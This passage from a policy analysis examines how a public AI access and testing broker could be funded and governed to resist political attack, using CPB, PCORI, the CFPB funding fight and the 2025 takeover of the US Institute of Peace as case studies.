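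Other organizations continued some of CPB's shared services. NPR kept running the radio satellite system, and the University of Maryland is preserving the corporation's archives. Other services changed purpose. CPB had distributed federal grants that helped stations replace equipment for emergency warnings, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency took over the program and offered the money to state, tribal and territorial emergency agencies in a notice that did not mention public stations.

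Losing an AI access broker would probably affect institutions just as unevenly. A large university could buy some computing time elsewhere or negotiate with a developer directly. A small college that could reach a frontier model only through the broker would be in Lakeland's position, with less hope of the kind of support a station can get from its listeners.

CPB's critics cited the federal deficit and the growth of other media, among other things, but their loudest complaint was about programs that CPB neither made nor scheduled. A broker could likewise lose its funding because a researcher it supplies publishes something that angers the government.

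### How much time the advance buys

Money voted in advance protects a broker from late budgets and government shutdowns. CPB's 2026 money would have become available on October 1, 2025, the day much of the government shut down, if Congress hadn't canceled it. Voting money in advance also protects a broker from a hostile President acting alone, because the President can attack the board and cut agency grants but can't cancel the appropriation. It doesn't protect a broker when the President and majorities in both houses want the money back.

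Suppose Congress funds an access broker the way it funded CPB. By January 2028, Congress has approved the broker's money for fiscal years 2028, 2029 and 2030. At the end of March 2028, the broker loses its support in Congress.

| What happens next | Broker funded yearly | Broker funded two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Congress votes no new money but leaves the old alone | Money ends September 30, 2028, after 6 months | Money ends September 30, 2030, after 30 months |
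| Congress passes no budget by October 2028 and the government shuts down | Closes until Congress acts | Keeps working |
| The President and both houses cancel all future money in June 2028 | Money ends September 30, 2028 | Money ends September 30, 2028 |

In the first case the broker gains 24 months to finish its evaluations, look for other funders and keep its staff from leaving all at once. It also stays open past an election. The broker funded yearly would close about five weeks before the November 2028 election, while the one funded two years ahead would still have more than 20 months of money when the new Congress met in January. CPB would have benefited in the same way, because its canceled money would have lasted until September 2027, almost nine months after the Congress elected in November 2026 convenes.

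This protection depends on when Congress passes its spending law, though. If a hostile Congress arrives in January 2029 before that year's law has passed, it can refuse to add money for 2031. The broker's funds would then end in September 2030, again about five weeks before an election. A third year of advance money would carry the broker past that election, and the five years that Ford proposed would outlast a presidential term.

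Paying money out earlier would help protect the broker from a rescission, but voting it more years ahead would not, because Congress can cancel five years of money in the same vote as two. After Congress rescinded its funding, CPB still held tens of millions of dollars from previous years, which the Treasury had already paid out and the rescission did not affect. Congress could therefore have part of each advance paid into the broker's own account as soon as it votes the money, enough to cover several months of salaries and the cost of closing properly.

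## PCORI and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau: funding outside yearly appropriations

The Corporation for Public Broadcasting got its money two years ahead, but Congress still had to approve it every year. Mandatory funding continues without a yearly vote until the law behind it expires or Congress changes that law. In 2010 Congress created two bodies funded this way. The Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Institute (PCORI), a nonprofit that pays for studies comparing medical treatments, seems to have worked through 2025 and 2026 almost undisturbed. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which supervises lenders and collects complaints about them, came close to running out of money because its acting director refused to request it.

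### PCORI's trust fund

Congress created PCORI in the Affordable Care Act. PCORI is a private corporation that makes awards to outside researchers, much as an access broker hands out computing time. Its money comes from a federal trust fund, a Treasury account reserved by law for a named purpose. *26 U.S.C. § 9511* makes this money available to PCORI "without further appropriation".

The law put $10 million into the account for fiscal 2010, $50 million for 2011 and $150 million for 2012, according to PolicyRisk's *Patient-centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*. From 2013 the account received $150 million a year plus the proceeds of a fee on health insurers and on employers that insure their own workers. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, also paid in. PCORI gets 80 percent of the total, and the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) gets 20 percent to publicize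 findings and build research data. PCORI's share grew from $120 million in 2012 to an estimated $563 million in 2019, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Extended Through FY2029*.

The original law provided money for only ten years. That funding expired at the end of September 2019 (Sarata, 2019, *Funding for ACA-Established Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund (PCORTF) Expired in FY2019*). Congress renewed it for another ten years that December, as part of a spending law. The renewal ended the Medicare payments and raised the fixed sums to make up for them, according to the Friends of PCORI Reauthorization Coalition, an advocacy group.

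The fixed part of PCORI's income now rises about 4 percent a year, from $275.5 million in fiscal 2020 to $399 million in 2029. It totals $3.3 billion over the decade, not counting income from the fee. The statute sets each year's amount, so nobody has to estimate PCORI's needs or request the money. The funding ends on September 30, 2029, eight months after the next presidential inauguration, so the Congress elected in November 2028 could let it lapse by not acting.

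The money still passes through the White House budget office before reaching PCORI. OpenOMB, a website that publishes the office's apportionment decisions, lists a yearly payment of $311.5 million under *Patient-Centered Outcomes Research Trust Fund*. The statute makes the money "available" to PCORI but doesn't order the office to pay it on a given date. An unfriendly budget office could try to use that wording to delay payments, although the Impoundment Control Act permits delay only for a few practical reasons.

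### A board that the President does not appoint

The Comptroller General, who heads GAO, appoints nearly all of PCORI's board to staggered six-year terms. The directors of the National Institutes of Health and of a small HHS research agency also have seats, which they can give to deputies. The President therefore controls two of about twenty votes. By contrast, the President appointed every member of the boards of the National Science Foundation and the Corporation for Public Broadcasting.

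This arrangement is vulnerable about every 15 years, when a Comptroller General's term ends. A commission of congressional leaders recommends candidates, the President nominates a successor, and the Senate must confirm the nominee. The most recent full term ended in December 2025. A President could use the nomination to try to influence PCORI, but the new Comptroller General would need several years to replace most of the board through ordinary appointments.

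An access broker could copy PCORI's board only if it had no power over developers, such as the power to order them to hand over models. The Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that Congress may not appoint officials who exercise significant authority under federal law, and it has since treated the Comptroller General as an officer of Congress. PCORI can have such a board because it only funds research and publishes results. A broker that distributed donated model credits, or tested models by agreement, could probably have one too.

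### A protected body or a quiet subject?

PCORI has had an uneventful two years. Its auditor gave its fiscal 2025 accounts a clean opinion, and GAO reviewed the audit and found no significant problems. PCORI is still making awards. On December 1, 2026, *Patients for Patient Safety US Awarded Funding for Project* (Nahum, 2026) announced $300,000 from PCORI for work on preventing missed, wrong and delayed diagnoses. The Rescissions Act of 2025, which ended funding for the Corporation for Public Broadcasting, did not affect PCORI.

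One explanation is that PCORI does nothing to make enemies. In 2010 opponents of the health law feared that officials would use studies of this kind to deny people treatment, so Congress limited what anyone could do with the findings. HHS's materials publicizing the research may not include practice guidelines or recommendations about payment, coverage or treatment (Congressional Research Service, 2019). Findings presented this way are unlikely to threaten a drug company or embarrass a President.

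The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) works on much the same subject as PCORI and receives part of the same trust fund, but it is inside HHS and also relies on yearly appropriations. In March 2025 HHS announced staff cuts and a reorganization, according to GAO. AcademyHealth's *AHRQ Funding Questions, Preventive Care, and the Evidence Needed* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the government had canceled more than 150 research grants and senators were asking what had become of AHRQ's appropriation. A month later, AcademyHealth's *Unanswered Questions Remain About AHRQ Funding and Grantmaking* (2026) described growing doubts about whether the agency still had enough staff to do its work.

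A low-profile subject was therefore not enough to protect AHRQ. But PCORI differs from AHRQ in having mandatory funding, its own staff and a board that HHS does not appoint. Legal separation probably matters at least as much as the funding, because a department can lay off its own employees regardless of which account pays them. Mandatory funding may also have helped inside HHS, where the planning office, ASPE, receives a small share of the trust fund and reports that its data projects continued through fiscal 2025.

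No President has wanted to abolish PCORI, so its record is only moderate evidence that its protections would hold against one who did. A broker that tests frontier models could not count on being left alone, because its reports would affect some of the world's most valuable companies. The White House has already removed one director of the American testing center over his links to a developer.

### The Prevention and Public Health Fund

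The same 2010 law created a much larger mandatory fund, the Prevention and Public Health Fund, and Congress has repeatedly taken money from it. The fund was to receive $500 million in its first year, rising to $2 billion a year from fiscal 2015, with no end date. In 2012 Congress cut it by $6.25 billion over nine years to help pay for canceling a reduction in Medicare's fees to doctors. In 2016 Congress took another $3.5 billion to help pay for a medical research law, and it cut the fund again in 2018.

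The executive branch also diverted money from the fund in 2013, when HHS moved about $454 million to help launch the federal health insurance marketplace, which had little to do with prevention. Since fiscal 2014 Congress has divided up the fund in its yearly spending laws, mostly among existing programs at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Much of the money has replaced ordinary appropriations instead of adding to them.

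The prevention fund was an easy target because of how Congress counts savings. When a law promises $2 billion a year indefinitely, Congress can cut that amount, claim billions in savings over the next decade, and spend them on something else. The fund also had no single recipient that would close if it shrank, because the HHS secretary could transfer the money among programs. PCORI's fund is smaller, and the statute names its main recipient, which had advocates ready to campaign when the money ran out in 2019. An AI access fund that supported "AI research and evaluation" with no named recipient would be in the same position as the prevention fund.

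### Drawing on the Federal Reserve

The CFPB gets its money from the Federal Reserve, which earns interest on its securities and charges banks for services. Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act, its response to the 2008 financial crisis. The Senate committee that drafted the funding section thought yearly appropriations had left financial regulators short of money and considered independent funding "absolutely essential" to them. The statute bars the appropriations committees from reviewing the money the bureau receives from the Federal Reserve.

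Each year or quarter, the director decides how much the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve's Board of Governors transfers that amount from the "combined earnings of the Federal Reserve System". The amount can't exceed a percentage of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for changes in labor costs. That percentage started at 10 in fiscal 2011 and reached 12 in fiscal 2013. A director who needs more may ask Congress for an ordinary appropriation.

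Payday lenders challenged this arrangement under the Constitution's rule that the government may spend public money only "in Consequence of Appropriations made by Law". A federal appeals court agreed in 2022 that the bureau's funding broke this rule, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision 7–2 in *CFPB v. Community Financial Services Association* (2024). Justice Thomas wrote that an appropriation is simply a law that authorizes spending from an identified source for identified purposes, and that the bureau's statute met this definition. He noted that early Congresses had funded the customs service and the post office from the fees they collected, without voting on an amount each year.

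Justice Alito warned in dissent that the ruling would allow Congress to give away its control over spending, one of its main checks on the executive. The majority answered that the Constitution requires a law, but not a yearly one. The decision removes most constitutional doubt about a standing fund for an AI broker, as long as the law names the source of the money and what the broker may spend it on.

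### A lower cap by simple majority

A year later, Congress cut the bureau's maximum income nearly in half. The budget law of July 4, 2025, reduced the cap from 12 percent to 6.5 percent of the Federal Reserve's operating expenses, or from roughly $820 million to about $445 million a year in 2025 terms.

Republicans did this through reconciliation, a procedure that lets the Senate pass changes to taxes and mandatory spending by a simple majority. They first tried to set the cap at zero, but the Senate parliamentarian advised that this broke the procedure's rules, which exclude policy changes whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. The rules therefore prevented Republicans from defunding the bureau completely but still allowed a severe cut.

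Congress can cut mandatory funding by simple majority through reconciliation, which normally can't be used to reduce discretionary appropriations. The President can also propose rescinding mandatory funds under the 1974 act, and Congress can approve the proposal by simple majority. President Trump proposed such a rescission in 2018 for children's health insurance funds. A broker with mandatory funding doesn't have to win a vote every year, but opponents who control both houses and the presidency could cut that funding with no more votes than it took to defund public broadcasting.

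### The director who would not ask

On February 7, 2025, President Trump made Russell Vought, his budget director, the acting head of the bureau. The next day Vought told the Federal Reserve that the bureau needed $0 for the coming quarter because it could operate on its reserves. According to a lawsuit by the bureau's employees' union and several nonprofits, he also ordered staff to stop all work, canceled contracts and closed the headquarters. In March a federal judge in Washington, Amy Berman Jackson, issued an injunction against dismantling the bureau while the case continued.

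By November the reserves were nearly gone, and Vought needed a different reason not to request money. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal opinions to the executive branch, supplied one. It concluded that "combined earnings" meant profits, calculated as the Federal Reserve's revenues minus its interest expenses. The Federal Reserve had been losing money since 2022, because it had raised interest rates and was paying banks more on their deposits than it earned on its securities. By this definition, it had no earnings to transfer. Vought asked Congress for an appropriation instead, and government lawyers told the court they did not know whether Congress would provide one.

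The office also argued that the statute didn't require the director to ask for money. Under the law, the Federal Reserve must transfer the money, and the director must only work out how much the bureau needs. The law doesn't specify which of them must contact the other. Directors had sent letters for 14 years, so nobody had needed to settle the point. The government's lawyers told a court in California that Vought had never refused to tell the Federal Reserve what the bureau needed, because the Federal Reserve had never asked.

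### What the courts decided

On December 30, 2025, Judge Jackson ruled that her injunction required the bureau to keep requesting money. She held that "combined earnings" means combined revenues, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *District court refuses to modify preliminary injunction against CFPB* (2025). Payments Dive reported that she noted the transfers had worked "seamlessly" since 2011, including the years when the Federal Reserve was losing money. Vought requested money on January 9 and received it.

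Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California gave fuller reasons in March, in a case three nonprofits brought. In his *Order Granting Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), he conceded that the statute does not specify who must contact whom. But government lawyers had accepted that the director must keep the bureau able to do its work, and Davila reasoned that this duty includes getting it funded. He also held that the director has no authority to calculate another institution's earnings.

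Davila also rejected the Justice Department's definition. Dictionaries support both meanings of "earnings", but the Federal Reserve isn't run for profit and keeps paying its bills when it makes a loss. It doesn't publish the measure of profit the Justice Department used, which subtracts some expenses but not others. Under that measure, the bureau would lose its funding whenever interest rates rose sharply, possibly during the next financial crisis. By January 2026 the government was arguing that the Federal Reserve had become profitable again, because its accumulated losses had shrunk from $243.8 billion to $243.7 billion. A broker would struggle to plan its staffing if its funding depended on changes that small.

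Consumer Finance Monitor's *Why Judge Jackson Is Wrong* (2026) makes the Justice Department's case. An earlier version of the 2010 bill would have required the Federal Reserve to fund the bureau regardless of the Federal Reserve's earnings, but Congress replaced it with one that named earnings as the source. Davila thought Congress had instead rejected the earlier bill's fixed funding formula, which would have given the bureau 10 percent of the Federal Reserve's expenses regardless of what the bureau needed. The change in wording gives the Justice Department's reading some support, but it doesn't explain why Congress would create a funding source independent of politics and then let it disappear whenever the Federal Reserve raised rates.

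In September Judge Ann Aiken ruled the same way in a case that a coalition of states brought in Oregon. She held that the statute requires the director to request the money, that "earnings" means gross revenue, and that Vought had frustrated "a lawful appropriations system devised by Congress", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of New York v. Vought*. She was the third district judge to reject the profits theory. The case was still open in October.

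Outsiders had to sue in each of these cases because a federal agency has nobody to bring its claim when its own head is trying to cut off its funding. The nonprofits could sue because they relied on information the bureau publishes from consumer complaints. An AI broker would need outsiders with a comparable stake, such as researchers already using its computing time or readers legally entitled to its reports.

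### Money without much work

Law360's *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory* calls the refusal to request funds a "now-suspended policy". *CFPB gets another acting director as OMB's Vought exits* (Berry, 2026) reports that Vought's term as acting director ended on August 1 and that Mark Paoletta, the bureau's chief legal officer, replaced him. The Oregon ruling requires Paoletta to request the money the bureau needs, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (2026).

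The director still decides how much that is. Davila ordered the bureau to go on requesting "the amount determined by the Director to be reasonably necessary". Vought asked for nothing and announced on a podcast that he was closing the agency. A hostile director who learned from those mistakes would ask for enough to pay a skeleton staff and justify the cut as efficiency. Judges would find that much harder to overturn, since they would have to decide how many examiners a consumer agency needs.

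The bureau has also survived while doing little. *Trump names former CFPB official Brian Johnson* (Sweet, 2026) reports that it has "largely been inoperable" under Vought and that much of its recent activity has gone into undoing earlier work. Accounts of the appeals court's June decision on mass layoffs differ. *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts* (Berry, 2026) reports that the court upheld the March 2025 injunction, while Law360's *DC Circ. Sends CFPB Layoff Fight Back To District Court* emphasizes that it sent the administration's latest layoff plan to Judge Jackson for review. In both accounts, the layoffs could not proceed immediately. In July the bureau and its union agreed to freeze them until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry, 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*).

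The President has nominated Brian Johnson, a Capital One executive who was the bureau's deputy director in his first term. According to Reuters' *US Senate panel votes to advance Trump pick for consumer watchdog* (2026), a Senate committee approved him by 13 votes to 11 in September, and the administration has said that he may decide whether to revive the layoffs. The bureau's funding has therefore lasted better than the work it was meant to pay for, largely because the President can dismiss and replace the director. Secure funding did at least keep the bureau in legal existence and most of its remaining staff employed, so a later director could restart it much faster than anyone could rebuild the public broadcasting corporation.

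### Why mandatory money is hard to get

Few small bodies have mandatory funding, mainly because Congress counts its cost differently from that of yearly appropriations. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates, or scores, how each bill would change mandatory spending over the next ten years. An authorization adds nothing to that total, so the House committee's bill for the AI testing center could authorize $20 million a year without Congress having to offset the cost. If the bill had provided $100 million a year in mandatory funding, CBO would have scored it at $1 billion, or about $1.2 billion if the amount grew by 4 percent a year.

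Sponsors then have to offset the cost. The House rules in force in 2026 require a bill that increases mandatory spending to cut other mandatory spending by at least as much. In the Senate, a member can object to a bill that would add to the deficit, and overruling the objection takes 60 votes. Congress often waives these rules for large and popular bills, but rarely for a small research body. Sponsors would have to take $1 billion from a program that has its own defenders. The Prevention and Public Health Fund repeatedly lost money because Congress cut it to offset other spending. A fee on industry, such as PCORI's fee on insurers, can help in the Senate, where new revenue can offset spending, but it does not satisfy the House rule, which counts only spending cuts.

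The appropriations committees have their own reasons to object, since they can no longer examine a program with a standing source of money, bargain over it or cut it in a bad year. They kept the public broadcasting advance out of permanent law in 1975 for this sort of reason. They can still get at some mandatory money by capping a fund's spending for a year and using the savings elsewhere in the spending bill.

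PCORI and the CFPB both got around these obstacles by being small parts of very large laws. Their cost was minor compared with that of reforming health insurance or financial regulation, and the party in power was going to pass those laws anyway. Congress renewed PCORI's fund the same way, in a year-end spending law. An AI broker's best chance of mandatory money is probably a provision in a large AI or tax bill, since a separate bill would draw attention to its cost.

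### Clauses for an AI access fund

Suppose the drafters of a large AI bill have room for such a provision and want to give $100 million a year to an access broker set up as a private nonprofit. The history of these three funds suggests what the text should include.

| Clause | What the law would provide | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | A dollar figure for each year, from the Treasury's general fund | A director who sets the need at zero; disputes over whether a source has "earnings" |
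| Indexation | Yearly increases of about 4 percent, printed in the statute | Loss of purchasing power |
| Named recipient | Money only for the broker, with no power to transfer it | Diversion to other programs, as in the Prevention and Public Health Fund |
| Automatic transfer | Payment in full every October 1, without a request, a further appropriation or apportionment | A head who won't ask; a budget office that delays |
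| Expiry | Ten years, then two more at the last year's amount unless Congress votes otherwise | A lapse through inaction, as happened to PCORI in 2019 |

The law should set the exact amount the access broker receives, rather than a maximum. The CFPB's statute sets only a maximum and lets the director choose the actual amount, which can be very low. That flexibility saves money when an agency needs less than usual, but an access broker could keep unspent money for a later year. *Senate Dems introduce bill to fully restore CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reported in June that all 11 Democrats on the Senate Banking Committee were backing a bill to restore the bureau's funding and lock it in. The bureau would have needed such a bill less if its funding had been fixed from the start.

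If costs rose by 4 percent a year, an unindexed annual payment of $100 million would buy only about 70 percent as much in the tenth year as in the first. A schedule of yearly amounts written into the law, like PCORI's, is better than a formula, because an official has to apply a formula and lawyers can dispute its definitions. Neither would keep up with the computing power that researchers need to study frontier models, which can double in a year or less. The schedule would therefore protect the broker's payroll more reliably than its hardware, and the broker would still need developers' donations.

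Automatic transfer is the most valuable of the five clauses. The broker's head would no longer have to request the money, because the law would require the Treasury secretary to pay a set amount by a set date. The secretary works for the President and could still refuse to pay, but a judge could order the payment without deciding what the broker needs or what "earnings" means. The law should also let the broker and its users sue if the money does not arrive. Once each year's money was in the broker's own bank account, a later rescission could not take it back. A federal office could not have such an account, since its money has to stay in the Treasury.

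Legislators may be more willing to approve a fund with an expiry date because it will come up for review, although a date this far off would not lower the bill's official cost, which covers only ten years. Leaving the date out would not necessarily protect the money, since Congress took money from the Prevention and Public Health Fund even though it had no end date. The two extra years would keep a distracted Congress from closing the broker by accident, and opponents would have to vote openly to end it sooner. If the fund started in fiscal 2028, its tenth year would end in September 2037, eight months after a presidential inauguration. The extra years would carry it to September 2039, well into that President's term.

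## The United States Institute of Peace: an independent corporation with its own assets

Money in an institution's own bank account is safe from rescission, but only while its own people control the account. The United States Institute of Peace, a research and training body, had its own bank accounts, headquarters and lawyers, and a board whose members the President could dismiss only in limited circumstances. In March 2025 the administration took control of the whole institute in about two weeks. A federal judge ruled the takeover unlawful in May, but an appeals court suspended that ruling, and the administration still controls the institute.

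### The design of 1984

Two senators who had fought in the Second World War, Mark Hatfield and Spark Matsunaga, led the effort to create a national "peace academy". Congress established the Institute as an "independent nonprofit corporation", in the words of the U.S. Code, with the powers of an ordinary nonprofit in the District of Columbia except the power to dissolve itself. By 2025 it employed more than 400 people on a private payroll, some of them in offices abroad. It could request its yearly appropriation directly from Congress, and the Office of Management and Budget could only comment on the request.

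The board has 15 voting members. The President appoints 12 of them to four-year terms with the Senate's consent. The other three are the secretaries of state and defense and the president of the National Defense University. No more than eight voting members may belong to the same party.

The statute gives the President three ways to remove an appointed member:

- for a felony conviction, malfeasance, persistent neglect of duty or inability to do the job, after consulting the board;
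- on the recommendation of eight voting members, for any reason;
- with the support of a majority of the members of four congressional committees.

The institute had its own assets, but federal funding and federal law limited the independence they gave it. Private donors gave $70 million for its headquarters on Constitution Avenue, and Congress provided $99 million. The institute owned the building, but the United States owned the land under it. The law let the institute set up a separate legal entity, the Endowment, to hold and invest money. In early 2025 the Endowment held $15 million of private donations and $10 million of unspent appropriations. But the institute could spend private gifts only on its buildings and on hospitality, so donors could not pay for its research. If the institute closes, everything it owns goes to the Treasury.

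### The takeover

On February 19, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order to shrink four bodies, including the institute. The institute was to keep only "the minimum presence and function required by law", according to the D.C. Circuit (2025), the federal appeals court in Washington. A White House spokeswoman later called it a "bloated, useless entity" that spent $50 million a year, as NOTUS's *Trump Appears to Have Renamed the U.S. Institute of Peace Headquarters* reports.

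Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia described what happened next, most of it undisputed, in *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson* (2025). The day after the order, administration officials told the institute that the law required little more than a board, a president and some reports. Government lawyers later explained that they counted only the duties the statute introduces with "shall", but most of the institute's work is listed under "the Institute may". The House bill for the AI testing center also uses "may" for publishing evaluations, so a hostile administration could argue that the center doesn't have to publish them.

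On Friday, March 14, the White House personnel office emailed the appointed board members that their positions were terminated. There were ten of them after a resignation that day, five Republicans and five Democrats. The emails gave no reason and relied on none of the three ways to remove a member. Only the three officials were left on the board. The same day, they signed a resolution replacing the institute's president, George Moose, a retired ambassador, with Kenneth Jackson.

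Staff from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a new office set up to shrink the federal government, tried to enter the headquarters that day. The institute turned them away twice, the second time when they came with FBI agents. Over the weekend the FBI told the institute's head of security that he was under investigation, and a senior federal prosecutor threatened to investigate anyone who obstructed access to the institute's computers.

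The institute had suspended its contract with its private security firm, fearing that the government would pressure the guards. DOGE officials did threaten the firm with the loss of all its government contracts. On Monday, March 17, several of the firm's guards returned and got in with a key the institute had not yet recovered. Moose and his security chief called the city police to report a trespass. The police let Jackson and the DOGE officials in and escorted Moose out.

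On March 28 the new leadership dismissed nearly all the staff. Around the same time, two of the three remaining board members, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, signed a second resolution. In it, they made Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE the institute's president and dismissed the Endowment's officers. They also told the Endowment's new president to move all the Endowment's money to the institute, and Cavanaugh to transfer everything the institute owned to the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings. GSA received the headquarters on March 29 and paid nothing for it. By mid-May the institute had four or five employees in Washington and no active programs.

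### Twenty months in court

The institute and five board members sued on March 18. Howell refused an emergency order the next day, partly because she could not yet tell whether the institute belonged to the executive branch. Her order, reprinted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *United States Institute of Peace v. Jackson*, also noted that the lawyers could speak for the institute only if Moose and the board still held office, which was the main question in the case. On March 31 the plaintiffs asked her to stop the transfer of the building. At a hearing the next morning, she learned that GSA had owned it since March 29.

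On May 19 Howell ruled for the institute. She held that it is part of the federal government but outside the executive branch, because it researches, teaches and informs without exercising executive power. Congress could therefore limit the President's right to dismiss its board. She added that even if the institute were part of the executive branch, it had so little executive power that *Humphrey's Executor* would protect its board. She ordered the board and Moose reinstated and declared the asset transfers void, as Michigan Public's *Federal judge blocks Trump's takeover of U.S. Institute of Peace* (2025) reported. Moose and some colleagues returned to the building that week.

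The ruling was in force for 39 days. On June 27 the appeals court suspended it, finding that the government would probably win because the institute "exercises substantial executive power", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Likely to Prevail on Appeal of Institute of Peace Firings* (2025). In July the full appeals court declined to reconsider the suspension. In September the court put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Slaughter*. The dismissed board members asked the court to lift part of the suspension, arguing that the wait endangered the institute's assets, but the court refused on November 26.

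A week later the State Department renamed the institute after the President to "reflect the greatest dealmaker in our nation's history", according to Connecticut Public's *Trump is fighting the Institute of Peace in court* (2025). His name went up on the headquarters. The statute, which only Congress can change, still calls it the United States Institute of Peace.

Howell's fallback argument no longer works because *Slaughter* overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Her main argument is still available, because the Supreme Court left room for bodies that exercise no executive power. But the appeals judges had already provisionally rejected that argument in 2025, and the institute's work abroad makes it harder to win, since courts leave foreign affairs largely to the President. An AI broker that distributes computing time would not have that particular problem.

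In September 2026 the dismissed board members went back to court to stop the administration from carving the President's name into the building's facade. The Justice Department said it had "no current plans" to do so, but on September 30 a divided panel forbade the carving until the court decides the appeal, according to Raw Story's *Judges twisted the knife on 'terrified' Trump's legacy obsession* (2026). The letters already bolted to the building stay up in the meantime. Ten months earlier, the same court had declined to protect the institute's other assets, perhaps because a judge can order someone to repay money, whereas carved stone is hard to restore.

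The court had scheduled arguments in the institute's appeal for November. On November 17, a panel considered how *Slaughter* affects the President's removal of members of two obscure boards, according to *DC Circuit weighs Trump’s takeover of two agencies after Slaughter ruling* (Birle, 2026). The institute's board is very probably one of the two. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December.

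### What control of the board delivered

The lawsuit is about whether the President could dismiss the board, but while it was in court, the takeover depended on who could sign documents in the institute's name. The board chooses the institute's president, who hires and fires staff and can transfer the institute's property. Three votes were enough to control the board, and therefore everything else. Even the institute's computer staff helped the new leadership get into its systems.

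Courts were much slower. The building changed hands 11 days after the lawsuit began, and Howell ruled seven weeks after that. If the institute wins, some of its losses will be much easier to reverse than others.

| What the institute had | What the new leadership did | What a final victory could restore |
|---|---|---|
| Board and president | Dismissed them | Their posts, if their terms have not run out |
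| Headquarters | Gave it to GSA for nothing | Ownership, if a judge voids the transfer again |
| $25 million in the Endowment | Ordered its transfer | The money, though perhaps only after a separate lawsuit |
| More than 400 staff | Dismissed nearly all of them | Jobs for those who still want them |
| Programs and offices abroad | Stopped the work | Permission to start again |

The money may be the hardest asset to trace. In April 2025 the institute's lawyers believed more than $20 million was still in various bank accounts. By mid-May they had told Howell that the money was gone and that they did not know where it went. They had also warned her that they might be able to recover it only by suing the government in the Court of Federal Claims.

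A victory also loses value with time. Every board term running in March 2025 will have ended by early 2029, and a President can lawfully fill those seats with allies if the Senate agrees. A reinstated board would still need a yearly appropriation, and it would have to recruit specialists who have had other jobs for two years or more and persuade foreign partners that the institute would not be shut down again. Rebuilding would be even harder for an AI testing broker, because its tests and its staff's knowledge of current models go out of date within months.

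### A board without government officials

The administration needed someone who could plausibly vote as a board member. If Congress had not reserved three seats for officials, dismissing the appointed members would have left the board empty. The President would then have needed the Senate to confirm new members before anyone could replace Moose.

Reserving board seats for officials can make it easier for a President to dismiss a body's head. The Inter-American Foundation, a small federal body that funds development in Latin America, had no such seats. The President removed its board and put Pete Marocco on it to dismiss the foundation's head, Sara Aviel. In June 2025 the same appeals court let her stay in her job, partly because Marocco had probably not become a member lawfully, according to The Washington Times (2025). Rubio and Hegseth, by contrast, were already lawful members of the institute's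 board. The Corporation for Public Broadcasting also had no reserved seats for officials, and the directors whom the President tried to dismiss stayed until it closed.

Congress could also have set the quorum as a fixed number. The institute's statute sets it at a majority of the board's members, and the takeover relied on counting only the three who were left. A rule requiring eight members, whatever the number of vacancies, would have given Moose a much clearer defense. A fixed quorum can leave a board unable to act, but that would have helped the institute in March 2025, because Moose had a fixed term as president and could run it from day to day.

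Taking all the appointments away from the President would have gone further. The White House would have had little basis for its dismissal emails, and the institute would have had a better case for being outside the executive branch. In her order of March 19, Howell counted the President's appointments and the cabinet members on the board among the features that made the institute look governmental, along with its grants of public money, its reports to Congress and its use of GSA's services. PCORI already has a board appointed mostly by the Comptroller General. Of the changes considered here, this one would probably have helped the institute most, because every later step in the takeover depended on the three officials' votes.

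### A foundation with its own trustees

The institute already kept its savings in a legally separate entity, the Endowment, but Rubio and Hegseth could dismiss the Endowment's officers and order it emptied in the same resolution that replaced the institute's president. A foundation protects assets from a captured board only if that board cannot choose or dismiss the people who run the foundation.

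Suppose the donors had instead given their money to a foundation whose trustees chose their own successors, and whose purpose was to support peace research rather than the institute itself. The dismissals of March 14 would not have affected the trustees, who could have refused if Jackson had asked them for money. If the foundation had owned the headquarters and rented it to the institute, Cavanaugh could have given away only the lease, which could have been written to end automatically if control of the institute changed hands.

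The trustees would also have been better placed in court, because nobody could have disputed their lawyers' right to speak for the foundation, whatever the President had done to the institute's board. Former employees, partners and a donor, who had weaker connections to the institute, brought their own case, *Pippenger v. U.S. DOGE Service*, but Howell refused them temporary relief as well. Chen and Puhala (2025) report that the case then went on hold too.

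There were limits to how much a foundation could have saved. Congress had paid for almost 60 percent of the institute's building, which stood on federal land, so Congress would probably not have let private trustees own it. The government could also have claimed the $10 million of unspent appropriations. The $15 million of private money would have been safest, but it would have covered less than four months of spending, based on the White House's figure of $50 million a year. Trustees can also give in to threats, as the security firm did when it faced losing its government contracts.

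Even so, an AI broker could protect a good deal this way at little cost. A foundation could hold donated cash, own the broker's testing software and keep current copies of its unclassified data and results. Similar copies would have helped the institute, whose former leaders suspected DOGE officials of throwing financial records into bins for shredding. Agreements with donors of computing time could let the foundation transfer their gifts to another host if control of the broker changed. If the broker's staff lost their jobs, the foundation could hire some of them so they could keep testing public models. Developers would have to agree separately before the foundation received access to unreleased models.

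A broker's gift rules would matter as much as its trustees. The institute's statute allowed private gifts to pay for maintaining its headquarters but not for researchers. A broker's statute should let donors fund salaries and research, and it should not require donated assets to go to the Treasury if the broker closes.

### Life without a yearly appropriation

Giving up federal money would have helped the institute least. The administration took over by using the board, the police and signatures on transfer documents. It did not need to cut the appropriation, and it did not first ask Congress to do so. A privately funded institute with the same board would have been vulnerable to the same emails and resolutions.

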